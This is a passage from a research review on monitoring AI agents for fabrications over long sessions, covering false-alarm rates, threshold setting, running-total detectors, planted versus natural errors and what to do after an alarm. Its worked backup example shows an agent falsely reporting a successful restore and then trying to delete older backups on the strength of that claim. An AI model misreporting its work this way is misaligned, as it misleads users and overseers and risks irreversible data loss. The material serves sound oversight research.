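Signals that take little computation can miss many errors. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two signals for catching a small model's wrong solutions to mathematics problems. With the permitted false-alarm rate at about 30 percent, a separate model trained to judge each step caught over 90 percent of the wrong solutions. The small model's own word probabilities, which take almost no extra computation, caught about half.

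### One session through the monitor

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a company's backups keep failing. This example shows what each stage contributes.

| Turn | What the agent does | Cheap signals | Record check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Summarizes an error log | Quiet | None |
| 37 | Explains at length how backups work, as the user asked | High ratio | The session's records don't cover it, but standard knowledge supports it |
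| 62 | Writes "I restored Sunday's backup and all 4,212 files were intact" | Quiet | The log shows that the restore command timed out and returned no file count |
| 63 | Tries to delete the older backups | Quiet | The command relies on the claim from turn 62, so the software blocks it |

The ratio caused a false alarm at turn 37, which led to one unnecessary check. The fabrication at turn 62 was short and in the agent's usual style, and it was checked against the record only because it reported an action. The same rule would have triggered a check of the claim about mixed-up credentials at turn 139, sixty turns before the user asked for proof.

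### False alarms add up

A monitor that looks at every turn has many chances to be wrong. If each sound turn independently has a false-alarm rate of *a*, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* turns is:

Chance = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

| Sound turns | Chance of at least one false alarm at 2 percent per turn |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

If turns were independent, keeping the chance of any false alarm over 200 turns at 5 percent would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 3,900 per turn. Real turns aren't independent, because a signal that is wrong on one turn will often be wrong on the next. False alarms therefore cluster in fewer sessions than this calculation predicts, and the exact share of sessions affected has to be measured on whole sessions.

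In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) describe a way to set a monitor's alarm threshold. They apply the monitor to complete successful runs, record the most alarming score in each, and set the threshold near the top of those scores. By their formula, keeping false alarms to 5 percent of runs with 95 percent confidence takes at least 59 successful runs, and keeping them to 1 percent takes at least 299. The guarantee assumes that later runs resemble these, so a new model or a new kind of task requires new successful runs.

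On one set of questions, the limit for false alarms was 40 percent of successful runs. Taking another model's scores at face value produced false alarms in 60 percent. The threshold based on whole runs reduced false alarms to 12 percent, but caught only 36 percent of failed runs. A fuller version, which also learned how scores change during successful and failed runs, caught 78 percent of failed runs, with false alarms in 31 percent of successful ones.

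A monitor can also wait for several suspicious turns before raising an alarm. If it requires two flagged turns within any three in a row, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 independent turns falls from 98 to about 14 percent. If a fabrication affects three turns in a row and the signal has an 80 percent chance of flagging each one, the rule catches it about 90 percent of the time, but never before the second turn. The rule almost always misses a fabrication confined to a single sentence in one turn. Waiting therefore suits gradual changes, but the monitor should check a report such as "I restored the backup" right away.

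Another method keeps a running total of the evidence:

New total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this turn's score − allowance)

With an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 1, scores of 0.4, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give running totals of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. The alarm sounds on the fourth turn, two turns after the scores first rose.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured this delay within single answers. The test used 2,700 answers, 943 of which contained a hallucination, and allowed an average of one false alarm per 100 sound tokens. A detector that kept a running total caught 24 percent of the hallucinations, after 11.5 tokens on average. One that scored each token separately caught 40 percent but took 17.9 tokens on average. Even these modest results required accepting roughly one false alarm per sound answer, since the answers averaged about 120 tokens.

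### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers often test detectors on planted errors because natural ones are rare, unpredictable and expensive to label, as Qiu and colleagues explain. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (BN, Shing and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detectors that work on planted errors also work on natural ones.

The researchers used transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients, each with a matching summary. They planted errors by removing facts from the transcript and leaving the summary unchanged. If a summary mentioned knee pain, for example, a language model rewrote the transcript without it, and medical scribes corrected the result. For the natural errors, four language models summarized conversations and clinical experts marked the mistakes. The table shows the correlation between each detector's score and the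 number of errors, where 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE, an existing detector that checks claims against a source | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| AlignScore, another existing detector | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| A language model asked to count unsupported facts | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| A language model that lists the facts in both texts, then compares the lists | 0.43 | 0.36 |

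FENICE scored highest on planted errors but was almost useless on natural ones. Comparing lists of facts worked nearly equally well on both, so a planted test can help developers build a good detector, but it can't show which detectors will keep working on natural errors. The natural errors weren't entirely natural, because BN and colleagues varied the instructions to induce mistakes. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, put errors elicited under such arranged conditions in a separate category.

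Planted errors are an even worse test for signals that depend on how a model writes. In BN and colleagues' planted set, the summary was accurate when written and became wrong only when the transcript changed. The writer invented nothing, so there was no reason for uncertainty or a change of style.

Sudden planted changes can also make a test too easy, because a real fabrication may fit the conversation perfectly. In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026), researchers inserted contradictions, changes of topic and irrelevant remarks into long conversations, and simple statistics about the words detected all of them.

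Some detectors trained on planted errors also catch real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on errors planted in peer reviews of scientific papers, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews. The detector caught all 20 real errors, but it also wrongly flagged 22.1 percent of the other reviews, about 250, so only about 7 percent of its alarms were correct.

### A validation study

A convincing test needs fabrications that models produced on their own in ordinary long sessions. It could follow these steps:

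1. The researchers fix the signals, thresholds and main outcomes before they see any results.
2. They collect complete sessions from several models, with full logs and copies of every source as it was at the time.
3. Two people independently use those records to label the claims in every flagged turn and in a random sample of unflagged turns. They see neither the signals nor which turns the monitor flagged.
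4. For each fabricated turn, the researchers find a sound turn by the same model, on the same topic and of about the same length.
5. They set thresholds on some sessions and test them on others, including sessions with a model and a topic that played no part in setting the thresholds.

Labellers need the tool results as well as the text. Badave and colleagues found that their automated judge sometimes counted an agent's honest report of a tool failure as a hallucination.

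The study would have to be large. At the rates Anthropic found in everyday use, collecting 100 invented key details would take about 30,000 uses, and collecting 100 unverified guesses stated as fact would take about 2,200. *AgentHallu* (2026) provides a smaller starting point, with 693 agent runs in which people marked the step responsible for any hallucination. But nearly two thirds of those runs contain a hallucination, so they can't be used to estimate how often an alarm would be correct in everyday use.

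Matched turns show whether a signal detects fabrication or only length and topic. Half of the matched turns are fabricated by design, so the share of alarms that are correct has to be calculated from the labels on all flagged turns, before any matching. The study should also report the share of fabrications caught, the share of sound sessions with any false alarm, the detection delay in turns, and the resources that checking requires. A missed fabrication should count as a delay lasting until the end of the session, or a monitor that catches only the easiest cases will look fast.

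Each signal also needs a result that would count against it:

| Signal | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Output-to-grounding ratio | Fabricated turns have higher ratios than matched sound turns | No difference once length and topic match |
| Register shift | Unexplained shifts are more common in fabricated turns | Style follows the user's style but doesn't change when sources disappear |
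| Resistance to correction | The model keeps fabricated claims more often than sound ones after the same objection | It keeps both equally often, or gives up the fabricated ones more readily |
| Probe or uncertainty score | It separates matched turns better than length or the question alone | No advantage on a new topic or model |

A finding of no difference also needs a confidence interval and a threshold set in advance. With 100 fabricated and 100 sound turns, all from different sessions, an AUROC of 0.5 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.42 to 0.58. If the researchers had decided beforehand that a useful signal must reach 0.6, this result would rule one out for this kind of session.

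### Do unstable phases come before failure?

A monitor would be more useful if it could warn of a fabrication before it happened. Pendyala claims in *Temporal Instability Phases Precede Reasoning Failure in Generative Models* that failures follow measurable phases of instability. The study rated 1,994 turns from 237 conversations on five criteria, including factual grounding, and calculated an instability score from recent failures to meet those criteria. High scores were associated with up to a 58 percent higher risk of a failure of some kind within five turns.

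That figure is the largest from 11 versions of the calculation and is based on 22 conversations. The smallest increase was 11 percent. More importantly for a monitor, the score did not predict hallucinations in any version.

The evidence that instability persists is also weak, because each score is based on a stretch of recent turns and neighbouring scores share most of those turns. In a seven-number moving average of random numbers, neighbouring values correlate at about 0.86, and Pendyala's neighbouring scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.85. The study compared its scores with shuffled ones, but shuffling removes the effect of the overlap, so the comparison can't rule out that the overlap produced the phases.

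A later version, *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, reports an AUROC of 0.806 for predicting failure over the next three turns in conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, 45.7 percent of turns counted as failures, so 84 percent of three-turn stretches would contain at least one if failures were spread at random. Failures included hallucinations, incomplete answers, faulty logic and other defects, with no separate results for hallucination. Pendyala found that instability rose before failures within the same conversation, but failures were so common that the five turns before one would usually contain another. This therefore doesn't show that instability rises before the first failure. The result may mostly reflect poor answers occurring in runs.

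*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports a stricter test. Three models had to keep track of changing information, such as warehouse stock, over 100 turns. A program tracked the right answer at every turn, and the questions stayed equally difficult. Accuracy fell from about 60 to 10 percent within 20 turns. The coherence of the models' reasoning fell far less, which is possible because a model can reason consistently from a wrong stock count. For the one model with complete data on repeated answers, the wording of those answers became more alike.

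Şenol counted a signal as an early warning only if it came before accuracy fell, kept false alarms under control and worked across models. No signal met all three criteria. The tests could detect only very large changes within one conversation, so they may have missed weaker warnings. They also measured wrong answers, which aren't always fabrications.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) reports more encouraging results. In most failing conversations, warnings came several turns before the first inconsistent answer, and abrupt changes of subject raised the risk. But the study concerned adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately tries to make the model fail. Instability could be one more reason to run a record check, but there is no good evidence yet that it predicts fabrication.

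### After an alarm

If the record check finds a fabrication, the software should first stop any action that depends on it. If the source is available, the software can show it to the model again and ask for a revised claim. It should then check later turns, because models sometimes repeat a claim they have withdrawn.

Adding a correction may not be enough. *Lost with a Map* (2026) found that information the user had replaced could still influence a model's behaviour. This is a reason to restart the session from the user's messages and the original sources, without the model's replies. In another experiment, Şenol gave models mathematics problems piece by piece. GPT-4o mini solved 69 percent when it could see its earlier replies and 90 percent when it could see only the user's messages.

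A correct summary can help even more. In the 100-turn test, models scored 52 to 59 percentage points higher when they received an up-to-date summary instead of the conversation. But a program that knew the right answers wrote those summaries, and a model's own summary could carry the fabrication forward.

Regular reminders are another option. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, compared periodic grounding, a single safety instruction and no intervention. The pilot used nine invented users and 27 conversations of 12 turns each. It also appeared, with identical figures, as *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, so the two papers count as one study.

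Two language models scored how far each conversation confirmed the user's unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Periodic grounding lowered the average by 0.55 points compared with no intervention. But it did no better than the single instruction (a difference of 0.03 points, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.18), so the pilot gives no reason to think that repeating the reminder helps. Liu and colleagues removed the instructions from the transcripts, but the judges may still have recognized the policies, since a program could identify the policy from the replies 56 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by guessing. The pilot measured agreement with users' beliefs, so it doesn't show whether reminders keep a model from inventing things itself.

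A person should review some alarms, especially if no record can settle the claim or the next step is hard to undo, such as deleting backups or publishing a draft. The reviewer should see the claim beside the relevant log entry, with a note of what is missing. With only a warning score, they would have to repeat the whole check, and they might stop doing it after a few false alarms.
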